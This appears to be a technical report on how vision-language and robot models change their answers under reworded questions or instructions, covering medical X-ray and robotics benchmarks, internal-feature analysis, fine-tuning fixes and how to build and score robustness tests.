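None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, so they can't show how often the newest models change their answers when a user rewords a question.

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested several models from 2026 with new questions instead of paraphrases. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each of 540 pictures that already had a benchmark question. It wrote the hardest one from the picture alone, without seeing the original question. The table compares percentage accuracy on the original and hardest questions.

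| Model | Original question | Hardest new question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58.9 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.8 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 | 42.0 |

Singla and colleagues describe the benchmark as controlling the phrasing of questions, but the hardest questions ask about different things. On a scale from 1 to 5, a Claude model rated their similarity to the originals at 1.3, and their difficulty at 4.1 compared with 2.5 for the originals. Human reviewers corrected the reference answer for 42.8 per cent of the hardest questions. These drops show that the models struggle with harder questions about the same pictures, but don't measure sensitivity to wording or give a flip rate.

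As a baseline, the study tested six smaller open models without the picture. They answered only about 1 to 9 per cent of the questions correctly, so general knowledge alone can't explain their scores with the picture.

*M³-Test* (November 2026) alters the question and the picture at the same time, using 1,500 questions and four open models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters. For the Qwen models, over a quarter of the items that survived every separate change to the question and to the picture failed when both changed together. Some of these failures are expected, because the combined test gives a model many more chances to fail. Each input has five kinds of change at four strengths, so an item has 20 altered questions and 20 altered pictures, but 400 combinations of the two. Even so, users often send an awkwardly worded question with a poor photograph, and separate tests of wording and image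 quality would miss these failures.

Average accuracy can also hide changed answers in medicine. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) paraphrased questions for four pathology systems and found no measurable loss of accuracy, although 8 to 23 per cent of the answers changed. *PSF-Med* (2026) found that even the most capable general-purpose models it tested changed some answers to reworded radiology questions.

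## Rewording in medical and robotic use

Changes in a model's answers caused by rewording matter more when a doctor or a robot acts on those answers. In radiology, some models often change their answers when a question is reworded, while others answer consistently partly because they make little use of the X-ray. Robots often make the wrong movements when an instruction uses a new name for a familiar object.

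### Chest X-ray questions in several wordings

*PSF-Med* tests whether medical VLMs contradict themselves when the wording of a question about a chest X-ray changes. For example, a model might answer "no" when asked about a pneumothorax and "yes" when asked about a collapsed lung, which is the same condition. The benchmark has 26,850 questions and 92,856 paraphrases. Its X-rays come from MIMIC-CXR in the United States, PadChest in Spain and VinDr-CXR in Vietnam. About 81 per cent of the questions ask whether a finding is present, and most of the others ask where it is.

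A GPT-4 model wrote the paraphrases. These need to be checked for changes in meaning, because a different answer may be correct if the question has changed. In the first version of the benchmark, software kept a paraphrase if its sentence vector had a cosine similarity above 0.90 with the original's. It also removed pairs in which one question was about a finding's presence and the other about its absence.

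SAIL Lab, the University of New Haven group behind the benchmark, says on its public leaderboard that every pair in the current version had to pass a check by GPT-5-mini, and that the judging rules are based on an audit of 1,200 pairs by clinicians.

Claude Haiku, the second judge, agreed with GPT-5-mini on 91.6 to 94.4 per cent of pairs. They disagreed on roughly 6 to 8 per cent, about as often as the steadiest models change their answers. Some of the changes that count against good models may be reasonable responses to a slightly different question.

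### Flip rates by question and by pair

*PSF-Med* defines the flip rate as the share of questions for which at least one paraphrase changes the model's answer, but its results also use the share of original-paraphrase pairs in which the answer changes. If a question has four paraphrases and the model gives a different answer for one of them, the flip rate is 100 per cent by the first count and 25 per cent by the second.

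The flip rates in the first version's main results are percentages of questions rather than of pairs. For MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, the flip rate on the American X-rays was 12.4 per cent for questions with three paraphrases, 15.1 per cent for those with four and 18.2 per cent for those with five. The average weighted by number of questions is 15.5 per cent, close to the 15.6 per cent in the main results. The model changed its answer on only 4.8 per cent of pairs.

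The revised paper reports flip rates of 3 to 37 per cent across nine models. Its main table counts pairs, as does the leaderboard, although the paper's formula still counts questions. The table in this report compares the first version's percentages by question with the leaderboard's percentages by pair.

| Model | US, questions | Spain, questions | US, pairs | Spain, pairs | Vietnam, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
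| MedGemma-27B | 8.1 | 9.9 | 6.4 | 13.9 | 8.1 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 9.3 | 26.8 | 7.4 | 17.8 | 0.8 |
| MedGemma-4B | 15.6 | 42.4 | 8.3 | 13.4 | 15.3 |
| CheXagent | 32.6 | 29.2 | – | – | – |
| LLaVA-Rad | 35.9 | 58.2 | 15.6 | 0.8 | 11.6 |
| RadFM | 55.1 | 58.0 | 13.7 | 32.8 | 54.7 |

The change in the unit of counting can't explain all the differences between the two versions. On the same test, the rate by pair should be lower than the rate by question, but for MedGemma-27B on the Spanish X-rays it is higher (13.9 against 9.9 per cent). LLaVA-Rad's rate on the same X-rays fell from 58.2 to 0.8 per cent, too large a drop for a change of unit to explain. The questions, the filter or the way of reading answers must also have changed.

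The two rates of 0.8 per cent are not good results, because in both cases the model answered "yes" to more than 98 per cent of the original questions and so had almost no opportunity to contradict itself. SAIL Lab leaves these results out of its averages.

### Small changes of framing

The kind of rewording made a large difference. These rates count paraphrases, because each paraphrase belongs to one type.

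| Type of rewording | Share of paraphrases | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 28.9% | 7.7% |
| Different sentence structure | 23.7% | 8.3% |
| Negation pattern | 18.0% | 39.4% |
| Different scope, such as adding "any" | 16.0% | 10.4% |
| More or less specific wording | 13.3% | 7.2% |

At these rates, negation patterns would cause about half of all changed answers, though they make up less than a fifth of the paraphrases. *PSF-Med* describes these patterns as changes in framing that keep the expected answer the same, such as replacing "Is there X?" with "Can X be identified?".

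Neither of those questions contains a negation, so it is surprising that the group is so much harder than the others. The group may be harder because some questions with the opposite meaning got past the first version's filter. The right answer to "Can pneumothorax be ruled out?" is the opposite of the right answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?", so a model that answered both correctly would count as flipping. The 39.4 per cent figure is therefore less reliable than the 7.7 per cent for synonyms, where a reversal of meaning is unlikely.

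### Steady answers without the X-ray

A low flip rate doesn't show that a model interprets X-rays well, because a model can be consistent without using the image. It might answer mainly based on how common each finding is. Rewording "Is there a pneumothorax?" doesn't change how common a collapsed lung is, so such a model's answer would usually stay the same. A model that relies on a faint shadow in the X-ray may give "yes" and "no" nearly equal probability, so a small effect of wording can change its answer.

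To test for this, *PSF-Med* replaced each X-ray with a blank image, a version of the blind baselines that general benchmarks use. It also swapped in another patient's X-ray. The table gives the results for questions about whether a finding is present in the American X-rays. All figures are percentages, with flip rates given as a share of questions.

| Model | Flip rate | Same answer with blank image | Answer changes with another patient's X-ray | Accuracy |
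|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4 | 85.0 | 19.6 | 74.8 |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2 | 66.4 | 30.8 | 71.2 |
| CheXagent | 28.1 | 71.2 | 26.4 | 68.4 |

MedGemma-27B changed its answers about half as often as MedGemma-4B when the wording changed, but it was far more likely to give the same answer without the X-ray. The X-ray changed only 15 per cent of MedGemma-27B's yes-or-no answers, so it can't have raised the model's accuracy on those questions by more than about 15 points. For MedGemma-4B, the limit is about 34 points.

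These figures don't prove that the larger model ignores X-rays. Suppose a finding is present in 15 per cent of X-rays and a model always answers "no" when given a blank image. Even if it read every real X-ray perfectly, its answer would match the blank-image answer 85 per cent of the time. MedGemma-27B was also slightly more accurate than the smaller model, so its steadiness could come from relying on general knowledge, from reading X-rays better, or from both.

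The trade-off is also inconsistent across the three models. CheXagent flipped most often, yet it gave the same answer with a blank image more often than MedGemma-4B. The larger MedGemma's lead in consistency is also much smaller on the leaderboard, which counts pairs. There it flips less than MedGemma-4B on the American X-rays (6.4 against 8.3 per cent) but slightly more on the Spanish ones (13.9 against 13.4 per cent).

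In *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan, who also created *PSF-Med*, give stronger evidence that a model can be consistent without using the image. They sorted each question by whether the model's answer stayed the same in all wordings and whether it changed when they removed the image.

| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same without the image |
|---|---|---|
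| **Same answer in all wordings** | Ideal | Dangerous |
| **Different answers** | Fragile | Worst |

LLaVA-Rad had a flip rate of 1.5 per cent on 732 questions about Spanish X-rays, but 98.5 per cent of its answers were in the "dangerous" category. It was right 82.6 per cent of the time, while always answering "yes" would have been right about 81 per cent of the time. Its answers were also confident, so a hospital that checked only accuracy, consistency and confidence might well approve it.

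The category names can mislead because they don't reflect whether an answer is correct. The X-ray changed MedGemma-4B's answers to 492 of 861 questions about Spanish X-rays, and only about six of the new answers were correct. In nearly all these cases, the model would have done better without the X-ray. The questions came from a collection of flips and are not typical, but they show that a model can depend on an image and still misread it.

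*PSF-Med* also measured MedGemma's attention in 200 X-rays on which radiologists had marked the abnormal area. The model's strongest attention covered 14.2 per cent of the marked area when its answers were consistent and 8.4 per cent when they flipped. This difference within one model doesn't fit a simple trade-off between consistency and use of the image. However, attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, and the sample is small.

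### Newer models on the hardest questions

In August 2026, SAIL Lab tested several newer general-purpose models on the 500 hardest questions from each collection. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model changed its answer.

| Model and setting | US | Spain | Vietnam | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, low reasoning | 6.8 | 3.1 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning | 11.2 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
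| Claude Opus 5, thinking off | 9.3 | 5.8 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, adaptive thinking | 7.9 | 7.6 | 13.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 8.9 | 3.8 | 17.7 | 9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 16.2 | 11.1 |

The leaderboard was last updated on 16 August, so these scores don't cover models released in the autumn of 2026.

These rates are not comparable with the others. MedGemma-27B averages 9.5 per cent on the full benchmark and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 9.7 per cent, but Sol was tested only on the hardest questions and might do much better on the full set. SAIL Lab warns against comparing the two. The first version's rates also differ because they count questions rather than pairs. With about four paraphrases per question, a model that changes its answer on 10 per cent of pairs could do so on anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent of questions.

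The ranking within the table also needs caution. The benchmark contains only pairs that GPT-5-mini classified as having the same meaning, which may give that model an advantage over the others. Kimi K3 and GPT-5-mini are too close to rank, and the order of the models changes between countries. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped least on the American X-rays and second most on the Vietnamese ones.

Letting Claude Opus 5 think before answering didn't make it more consistent overall. Its rate fell on the American X-rays but rose on the other two sets. The leaderboard doesn't include accuracy or blank-image results for these models, so it can't show whether the more consistent ones read the X-rays better or rely more on general knowledge.

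### A feature inside MedGemma

*PSF-Med* also looks for a cause inside MedGemma-4B, using a sparse autoencoder as Jia and colleagues did with CLIP. Across 158 cases in which two wordings of a question received opposite answers, one feature in layer 17 of 34 often had very different values for the two wordings.

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports the margin for two questions about fluid around the lungs. The margin is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". "Is there pleural effusion?" had a margin of 8.75, which means "yes", and "Is pleural fluid present?" had a margin of −0.625, which means "no". The feature's value was 0 for the first question and 268 for the second.

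To test whether the feature affects the answer, the researchers removed the difference it made. If x is the model's internal vector for the paraphrase, Δf is the change in the feature's value and w is the direction that the feature adds to the vector, the altered vector is:

x_patched = x − Δf · w

In the effusion example, this raised the margin from −0.625 to 2.0 and restored the answer "yes". It recovered 28 per cent of the original gap, compared with an average of 8 per cent for ten randomly chosen features.

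*PSF-Med* reports that, across all 158 cases, the same change recovered 45 per cent of the gap on average and restored the original answer in 23 (15 per cent). In 158 other cases, where the model had been consistent, it changed the margin by only 0.03 on average. The feature therefore affects answers, but removing its effect left 135 contradictions in place.

The feature's meaning is less certain. *PSF-Med* interprets it as a response to formal language that makes the model more reluctant to say "yes", and reports values of 280 to 386 for formal questions and at most 50 for casual ones such as "Does this show X?". But in the fine-tuning paper, "Does this show pneumothorax?" gave a value of 296, while the formal "Can you exclude pneumothorax?" gave 0. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude in that paper that the feature separates questions about presence from questions about absence.

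Their effusion example doesn't fit that explanation, because both wordings are questions about presence. In another pair, the formal "Is there evidence of pulmonary nodules?" gave 0 and the casual "Can you see any lumps in the lungs?" gave 185, the reverse of what the formality explanation predicts. The evidence that the feature influences answers is therefore stronger than the evidence for either explanation of what it means.

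### Clamping and standard wording

Clamping sets the feature to zero for every question, so the model can't use it. A simpler remedy is to leave the model unchanged and rewrite each question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" before the model receives it. *PSF-Med* tested both on MedGemma-4B with the American X-rays. Flip rates are per question, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | Flip rate | Accuracy | Same answer with blank image |
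|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.6 | 78.2 | 66.4 |
| Clamping | 10.8 | 76.9 | 63.1 |
| Standard wording | 12.4 | 77.6 | 65.9 |
| Both | 9.2 | 76.1 | 62.4 |

Clamping reduced the flip rate by almost a third and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. It also made the model's answers depend slightly more on the X-ray, so the model didn't become more consistent by ignoring the image. Clamping a different feature of similar strength had almost no effect. On the Spanish X-rays, clamping lowered the flip rate from 42.4 to 33.8 per cent, so most contradictions remained.

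Standardising the questions' wording helped less than one would expect. If the software turns every paraphrase of a question into the same sentence, the model receives identical input and should give the same answer. The remaining flips must therefore come from wordings that the software didn't recognise or matched to the wrong finding. It recognises 14 findings and leaves about 12 per cent of questions unchanged. A better list of synonyms might remove many more flips without changing the model.

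### Training for consistency

Sadanandan and Behzadan also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning MedGemma-4B on 500 pairs of questions. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added components, which amounted to about 0.1 per cent of the model's parameters.

Their first attempt trained only for consistency. If p is the model's pair of probabilities for "yes" and "no" on the original question and p′ is the pair for the paraphrase, the consistency loss is:

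L_consistency = ½ [D(p‖p′) + D(p′‖p)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are and is zero only when they are identical. A model that reads every X-ray correctly and treats both wordings alike has a loss of zero, but so does a model that always gives "yes" a probability of 99 per cent. Always saying "yes" is much easier to learn. MedGemma began doing this during the first pass through the training data, and its accuracy fell to chance.

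The solution was to add a second term for accuracy. With y as the correct answer, it is:

L_accuracy = −log p(y) − log p′(y)

Training then minimises the sum of the two terms. For the model that always gives "yes" a 99 per cent probability, the accuracy term is 0.02 when "yes" is right but 9.2 when "no" is right, so always saying "yes" is no longer a good solution.

On 158 test questions about American X-rays, the joint loss reduced the number of questions with a flip from 23 (14.6 per cent) to 7 (4.4 per cent). The number of correct answers fell from 133 to 130, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On 250 questions about Spanish X-rays, which the training hadn't used, the reported flip rate fell from 13.6 to 7.8 per cent. However, 7.8 per cent of 250 is 19.5, so the second rate can't come from a simple count of questions.

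The researchers put the LoRA components in layers 15 to 19 because of the feature in layer 17. This reduced the average difference in margin between wordings by 80 per cent. Putting them in layers 0 to 10 reduced it by 86 per cent, so the best place to fix a problem in a network isn't necessarily where it appears.

Training for consistency can also make a model rely less on the image. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan tested fine-tuned versions of MedGemma-4B on 98 questions about American X-rays. About half of the questions had the answer "yes". All figures are percentages, and the last column is the sum of the "dangerous" and "worst" categories.

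| Version | Flip rate | Dangerous | All answers unchanged without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.9 | 25.5 | 55.1 |
| Fine-tuned in 5 layers | 20.4 | 58.2 | 65.3 |
| Fine-tuned in all 34 layers | 4.1 | 78.6 | 80.6 |

The "dangerous" share exaggerates the change. An answer can be in that category only if it is consistent, so the share tends to rise when flips become rarer, even if the model uses the image as much as before. The last column avoids this and shows a smaller but still substantial increase, from 55 to 81 per cent. The same problem affects the correlation of −0.89 that the paper reports between flip rate and "dangerous" share across ten combinations of model and dataset, but using all unchanged answers instead weakens it only slightly, to −0.83.

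The conflict does not always occur. On the American X-rays, fine-tuning LLaVA-Rad lowered both its flip rate, from 30.8 to 21.8 per cent, and its share of unchanged answers, from 79.5 to 67.9 per cent.

*Consistent but Dangerous* mentions only the consistency term when describing its training, so its results may not apply to the joint loss. After training with the joint loss, MedGemma answered 82.3 per cent of questions correctly on a test set split evenly between "yes" and "no" answers. A model that ignored the X-rays could hardly score so high unless the answers could be guessed from the questions. Running the same test without the images would show whether they could.

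### Robots that receive reworded instructions

A doctor can check a surprising answer by asking again or looking at the X-ray, but a robot that misinterprets an instruction starts moving immediately. Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually build these models by fine-tuning a VLM on a small number of demonstrations.

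The standard test for these models, LIBERO, uses the same instructions in training and testing. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) changes only the instructions in LIBERO-Goal, a group of simulated tasks that all start from the same scene, so the robot has to rely on the instruction to know what to do. Its 4,092 paraphrases cover 43 combinations of changes to the action and the object. For example, "Turn on the stove" might become "Switch on the stove", "Turn on the cooktop" or "Could you turn on the stove?".

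The table gives results for seven versions of robot models, in percentages. "Different path" is the share of failures in which the robot's movements were unlike those in its successful attempts.

| Model | Original instructions | Paraphrases | Different path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 92.5 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 91.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on these tasks | 97.9 | 64.7 | 95.5 |
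| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four times as many tasks | 96.1 | 63.7 | 90.9 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 | 86.3 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 | 92.2 |
| π0.5, with its VLM frozen during fine-tuning | 78.6 | 39.1 | 79.5 |

Success rates fell by 23 to 52 points when robot instructions were paraphrased. VLA-Adapter had the second-highest score on the original instructions but succeeded on fewer than half of the paraphrases. Training on more tasks didn't help OpenVLA-OFT, probably because the extra tasks didn't teach it new names for the same objects.

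Renaming objects lowered success rates the most. The OpenVLA-OFT model trained only on these tasks succeeded 90.0 per cent of the time when the instruction used the object's usual name and 41.7 per cent when it used another. Across the seven versions, this gap ranged from 20 to 51 percentage points. Kim and colleagues suggest that the training data usually has only one name for each object, so the models learn to match that word without learning what it refers to. In general VLM tests, by contrast, synonyms are often among the less harmful changes.

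Indirect instructions also lowered success, from 82.7 per cent with the original action wording to about 48 per cent with questions and hints. Some of these failures are debatable, because a person who hears "Is the stove heating up?" might just answer the question, and "The stove is still off" could be a remark. "Turn on the cooktop" is clearly an instruction, so the results for renamed objects are better evidence of a weakness.

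Kim and colleagues also weighted each success by how much the paraphrase differed from the original. They define the distance as:

distance = 1 − (½ × similarity of key words + ½ × similarity of grammatical structure)

With this weighting, VLA-Adapter's score fell from 46.3 to 36.1, while π0.5's fell only from 71.4 to 65.4. VLA-Adapter evidently succeeded mostly on the easier paraphrases.

To find out how the robots failed, the researchers compared the path of the robot's hand in each failure with the average path of successful attempts at the same task. They counted a failure as a different path if it was further from that average than any success. Between 80 and 96 per cent of failures met this test, which suggests that the robots usually misunderstood the task rather than carrying it out clumsily. However, the test doesn't identify what the robot was trying to do. A robot that dropped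 an object early and then moved erratically could also meet it.

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran the same paraphrases on six released robot models. For the two models that both studies tested, its results were almost the same as the other study's, at 71.3 per cent for π0.5 and 75.7 per cent for Xiaomi-Robotics-0. All six models scored within 1.6 points of one another on the standard LIBERO tasks but ranged from 51.2 to 82.2 per cent on the paraphrases, so the standard scores gave almost no indication of how much the models would differ.

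Scores also depend on which paraphrases are used. The six models averaged 70.9 per cent on the reworded instructions from *LIBERO-Para* and 84.3 per cent on a different set. Cosmos Policy ranked fifth on *LIBERO-Para* but second on the other set. Robustness to changes in the camera, lighting and layout was almost unrelated to robustness to paraphrases, although six models are too few to establish a general pattern.

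A robot can also be too insensitive to its instructions. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that models with over 90 per cent success on standard LIBERO kept producing the same movements when the instruction was corrupted or meaningless. They also kept grasping when an irrelevant item had replaced the target object. This resembles a medical model that gives the same answer without the X-ray. Such a robot would pass a paraphrase test in any scene where only one task was familiar. The tasks in LIBERO-Goal all share a starting scene, so a robot needs the instruction to tell which task to do.

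All these robot tests took place in simulation. Real cameras and objects could make the failures more or less common. A wrong movement near people or fragile objects could also cause injury or damage, which a success rate doesn't measure.

### Models that score a robot's work

VLMs also help train robots. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries a task many times and learns to repeat whatever earns a high reward. A VLM can supply the reward by comparing images of an attempt with a written goal and estimating how much progress the robot made. The same attempt should get the same reward however the goal is worded.

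*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested rewording with 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 checked paraphrases of their goals, about nine per recording. Some paraphrases changed words, some changed sentence structure, and others switched between describing the action ("close the drawer") and describing the result ("the drawer should be shut").

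Rewording the goal could substantially change the estimated progress, and sometimes changed the verdict on identical behaviour from failure to success. Both proprietary and open models had this problem, and it grew as the paraphrases moved further from the original wording. Larger models and explicit reasoning didn't reliably reduce it.

An unstable reward could do more lasting harm than a single misunderstood instruction. If a VLM scores a failed attempt as a success, the robot learns to repeat the failure and may keep doing so after training, whatever wording its users choose. A rewording that lowered all scores equally would still leave the best attempt with the highest reward, but one that raised some scores and lowered others, or changed which attempts counted as successes, could teach the robot the wrong behaviour. Jeung and colleagues measured the scores but did not train robots with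 them, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Choosing a more accurate model may not be enough to prevent such errors. *GridWM-Judge* tested 13 VLMs as judges of success in simple grid worlds and found that models better at predicting the next state didn't necessarily give steadier verdicts. Specialised training looks more promising. Jeung and colleagues found that models built to score robots, and trained on examples of how far real attempts had progressed, were much more stable than general-purpose VLMs.

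## How to build a broader robustness test

A tester can turn an ordinary benchmark into a broader test by adding variants of its questions and pictures. Most of the work goes into ruling out reasons for a changed answer other than poor robustness, such as a paraphrase that changes the question's meaning. The table lists the steps and the error each prevents.

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
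| 1. Define the users and scenes | Testing wordings and pictures that hardly anyone produces, or leaving out those of a whole group |
| 2. Collect or generate variants | Treating the score for one wording as the score for all |
| 3. Check that the meaning and answer are unchanged | Counting a correct answer to a different question as a flip |
| 4. Add variants whose answer should change | Rewarding a model that always gives the same answer |
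| 5. Run the questions without the pictures | Crediting a model with using the picture when it used only the text |
| 6. Repeat identical inputs | Blaming the wording for random variation |
| 7. Report results by type of variation | Hiding a severe weakness in an average |

The paired photographs in *NaturalBench* already cover steps 4 and 5.

### Choosing users and wordings

A flip rate describes only the wordings in the test, so the tester first has to decide whose wordings to include. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) recommend naming the target users and then writing explicit rules for how they phrase things. They warn that a language model given no such rules produces paraphrases that differ from what real users write. Their rules, for text-only models, cover prepositions, synonyms, active and passive voice, formal style and African American English. If accuracy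 falls for one of these types of wording, the tester knows which users the drop is likely to affect.

The same applies to pictures. For an app that answers questions about household photographs, the list of scenes might include dim rooms, cluttered tables and objects cut off by the edge of the frame.

Variants can come from four main sources.

| Source | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People's own wordings | Closest to real use | Expensive, and privacy rules limit access to real users' questions |
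| Templates | The tester controls exactly what changes | Little variety and some odd sentences |
| Language models | Cheap, fluent and varied | Some paraphrases change the meaning, and the language may be too standard |
| Translation into another language and back | Cheap and needs no rules | The tester can't control what changes, and details may get lost |

Tests made only of language-model paraphrases may be too mild. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice text benchmarks. Typing errors and other word-level changes lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by up to 6.5 points on average, but paraphrases by GPT-4o lowered it by only 0.4. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the losses were 9.3 and 5.7 points. Models may simply handle paraphrases better, or GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. Part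 of the gap could also arise because each figure is for the most damaging variant in its group, and a larger group is more likely to include a very damaging one.

A reasonable compromise is to have people write wordings for a few hundred questions and use a language model to extend the set. The writers should see the picture and a note of what the user wants to know, but not the original question, since people who have just read a question tend to reuse its words. If the models being tested score lower on the human wordings than on the generated ones, the generated part of the test is too easy.

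### Checking that the meaning is unchanged

Two questions can have the same answer for one picture without meaning the same thing. For a photograph of two dogs and no other animals, "How many dogs are there?" and "How many animals are there?" both have the answer "two". *PSF-Med* keeps a paraphrase only if its answer would match the original's for every possible X-ray. Romanou and colleagues use a looser rule, requiring only that the paraphrase keep the expected answer and the information needed to reach it. The looser rule is enough for measuring accuracy on fixed pictures, but a test that also swaps the pictures needs the stricter one.

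Human annotators are the most trustworthy check on paraphrases if they have clear instructions. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) told its annotators to ignore differences in style and word order, but to reject a paraphrase if it reversed a negation or comparison, changed a number or name, swapped subject and object, or changed the modality, such as from "is" to "might be".

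A language model judge can compare thousands of pairs cheaply, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the paraphrases or the models under test. Using a judge from a different company reduces this risk.

Software can detect a paraphrase that has lost or added a detail by checking whether the original and the paraphrase entail each other. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "There is a white dog" entails "There is a dog", but not the reverse.

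Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) combined all three in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They tested 13 text-only models on paraphrases written by GPT-4.1-mini. Software removed any paraphrase that shared 80 per cent or more of its words with the original, and the rest had to pass both a GPT-4.1-mini judge and a two-way entailment check. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4 to 98.0 per cent of them, depending on the dataset, so between 2 and 8 per cent of the paraphrases may still have changed the meaning.

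That small share of faulty paraphrases matters for good models, because the steadier a model is, the larger the share of its apparent flips they can cause. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, also requiring GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase raised agreement with people from 92.4 to about 97.7 per cent. Faghih and colleagues' conclusion that their findings don't depend on the strictness of the filter holds for weaker models such as Llama 3 8B, where the share of questions whose original answer differed from the most common answer across wordings fell only from 13.7 to 13.1 per cent. But it fell from 3.1 to 2.0 per cent for GPT-4.1, and from 2.7 to 1.4 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini.

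Faulty paraphrases are much more common before filtering. For *PSF-Med*, GPT-4 wrote five or six paraphrases per question, and the judge rejected roughly a third of them, leaving an average of 3.5. The judge rejected 93.3 per cent of the paraphrases that used negation patterns. Some of these rejections may have been too strict, but paraphrases with a negation clearly need special care. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which paraphrased almost 54,000 text questions, avoided the problem by telling the language model not to use negations.

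Automatic filters also work better for some kinds of rewording than for others. Chataigner and colleagues had people rate 4,452 paraphrases and compared the ratings with their filters' decisions. People accepted 93 per cent of the formal-style paraphrases that the filters had accepted, 67 per cent of those with synonyms and only 43 per cent of those that switched between active and passive voice. The raters rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, sounded unnatural or broke the rules for their type.

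Some changes of meaning are hard to notice. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), a question required two terms that describe the weather. A language model reworded the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" as "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The content is the same, but the new option is no longer two terms, so it doesn't fit the question.

Templates need even closer checking, because one mistake affects every item. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether language models that grade text give the same verdict when the instructions change. They withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark, partly because one template reversed the meaning of the answers, which raised every model's measured disagreement. Their software now checks that both templates in a pair allow the same answers and that no answer has opposite meanings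 in the two.

However, faulty paraphrases don't explain most flips. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) examined 114 flips by a fine-tuned medical VLM and attributed only ten to paraphrases that reversed the question or changed what it asked about the finding.

People should check a random sample of all pairs, not only those on which a model changed its answer. If they checked only those, they would miss faulty paraphrases on which the answer stayed the same, and these would still count in the model's favour.

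### One set of answers, several scores

Suppose a model answers 200 yes-or-no questions about pictures, each in five wordings. It gets 120 questions right in all five wordings, 60 right in three and 20 right in none.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | (120 × 5 + 60 × 3) / 1,000 | 78% |
| Worst-case accuracy (right in every wording) | 120 / 200 | 60% |
| Best-case accuracy (right in at least one wording) | 180 / 200 | 90% |
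| Questions with any disagreement | 60 / 200 | 30% |
| Disagreeing pairs of answers | 60 × 6 / 2,000 | 18% |

The last row counts every pair of wordings. Five wordings make ten pairs per question, or 2,000 for the whole test. If a model answers a question correctly in three wordings and wrongly in two, 3 × 2 = 6 of the ten pairs disagree. The 20 questions the model always gets wrong add no disagreement, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must be the same. With open-ended questions, wrong answers can also differ from one another.

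Some studies compare each paraphrase only with the original wording, which gives four pairs per question. In this example, the rate would be 15 per cent if the model answered the original wording correctly for all 60 unstable questions and 22.5 per cent if it answered all 60 incorrectly.

*Brittlebench* uses another measure, the share of the variation in correctness that occurs between wordings of the same question. If p is the share of wordings that the model gets right for a question and p̄ is the average over all questions, the measure is:

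share due to wording = average of p(1 − p) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

In the example, the numerator is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.072 and the denominator is 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.172, so the share is 42 per cent. A paper could truthfully report instability of 18, 30 or 42 per cent from the same answers, depending on the denominator.

A model's average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when rewording the questions changes many of its answers. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing typically changed average accuracy by no more than 5 points, but models gave conflicting answers on up to 47 per cent of questions.

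### Separating wording from random noise

Many models choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same input differently each time. *Evaluating Variance in Visual Question Answering Benchmarks* (2025) notes that most developers of multimodal models report a single score and ignore this variation. A tester can measure it by sending each wording at least twice without changing anything. If identical repeats disagree in 5 per cent of pairs, the other 13 of the 18 points in the example must come from the wording.

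For yes-or-no questions, this subtraction has an exact meaning. Let p and q be the model's chances of answering "yes" to two wordings. Then:

disagreement between wordings = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

average disagreement between repeats = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

difference = (p − q)²

The remainder is the squared gap between the two chances, which is zero only if the wording makes no difference. But squaring makes small gaps smaller. If one wording always gets "yes" and the other always gets "no", the squared gap is 100 per cent. If random choice changes the chances of "yes" to 80 and 20 per cent, the squared gap is only 36 per cent, although the model still favours opposite answers.

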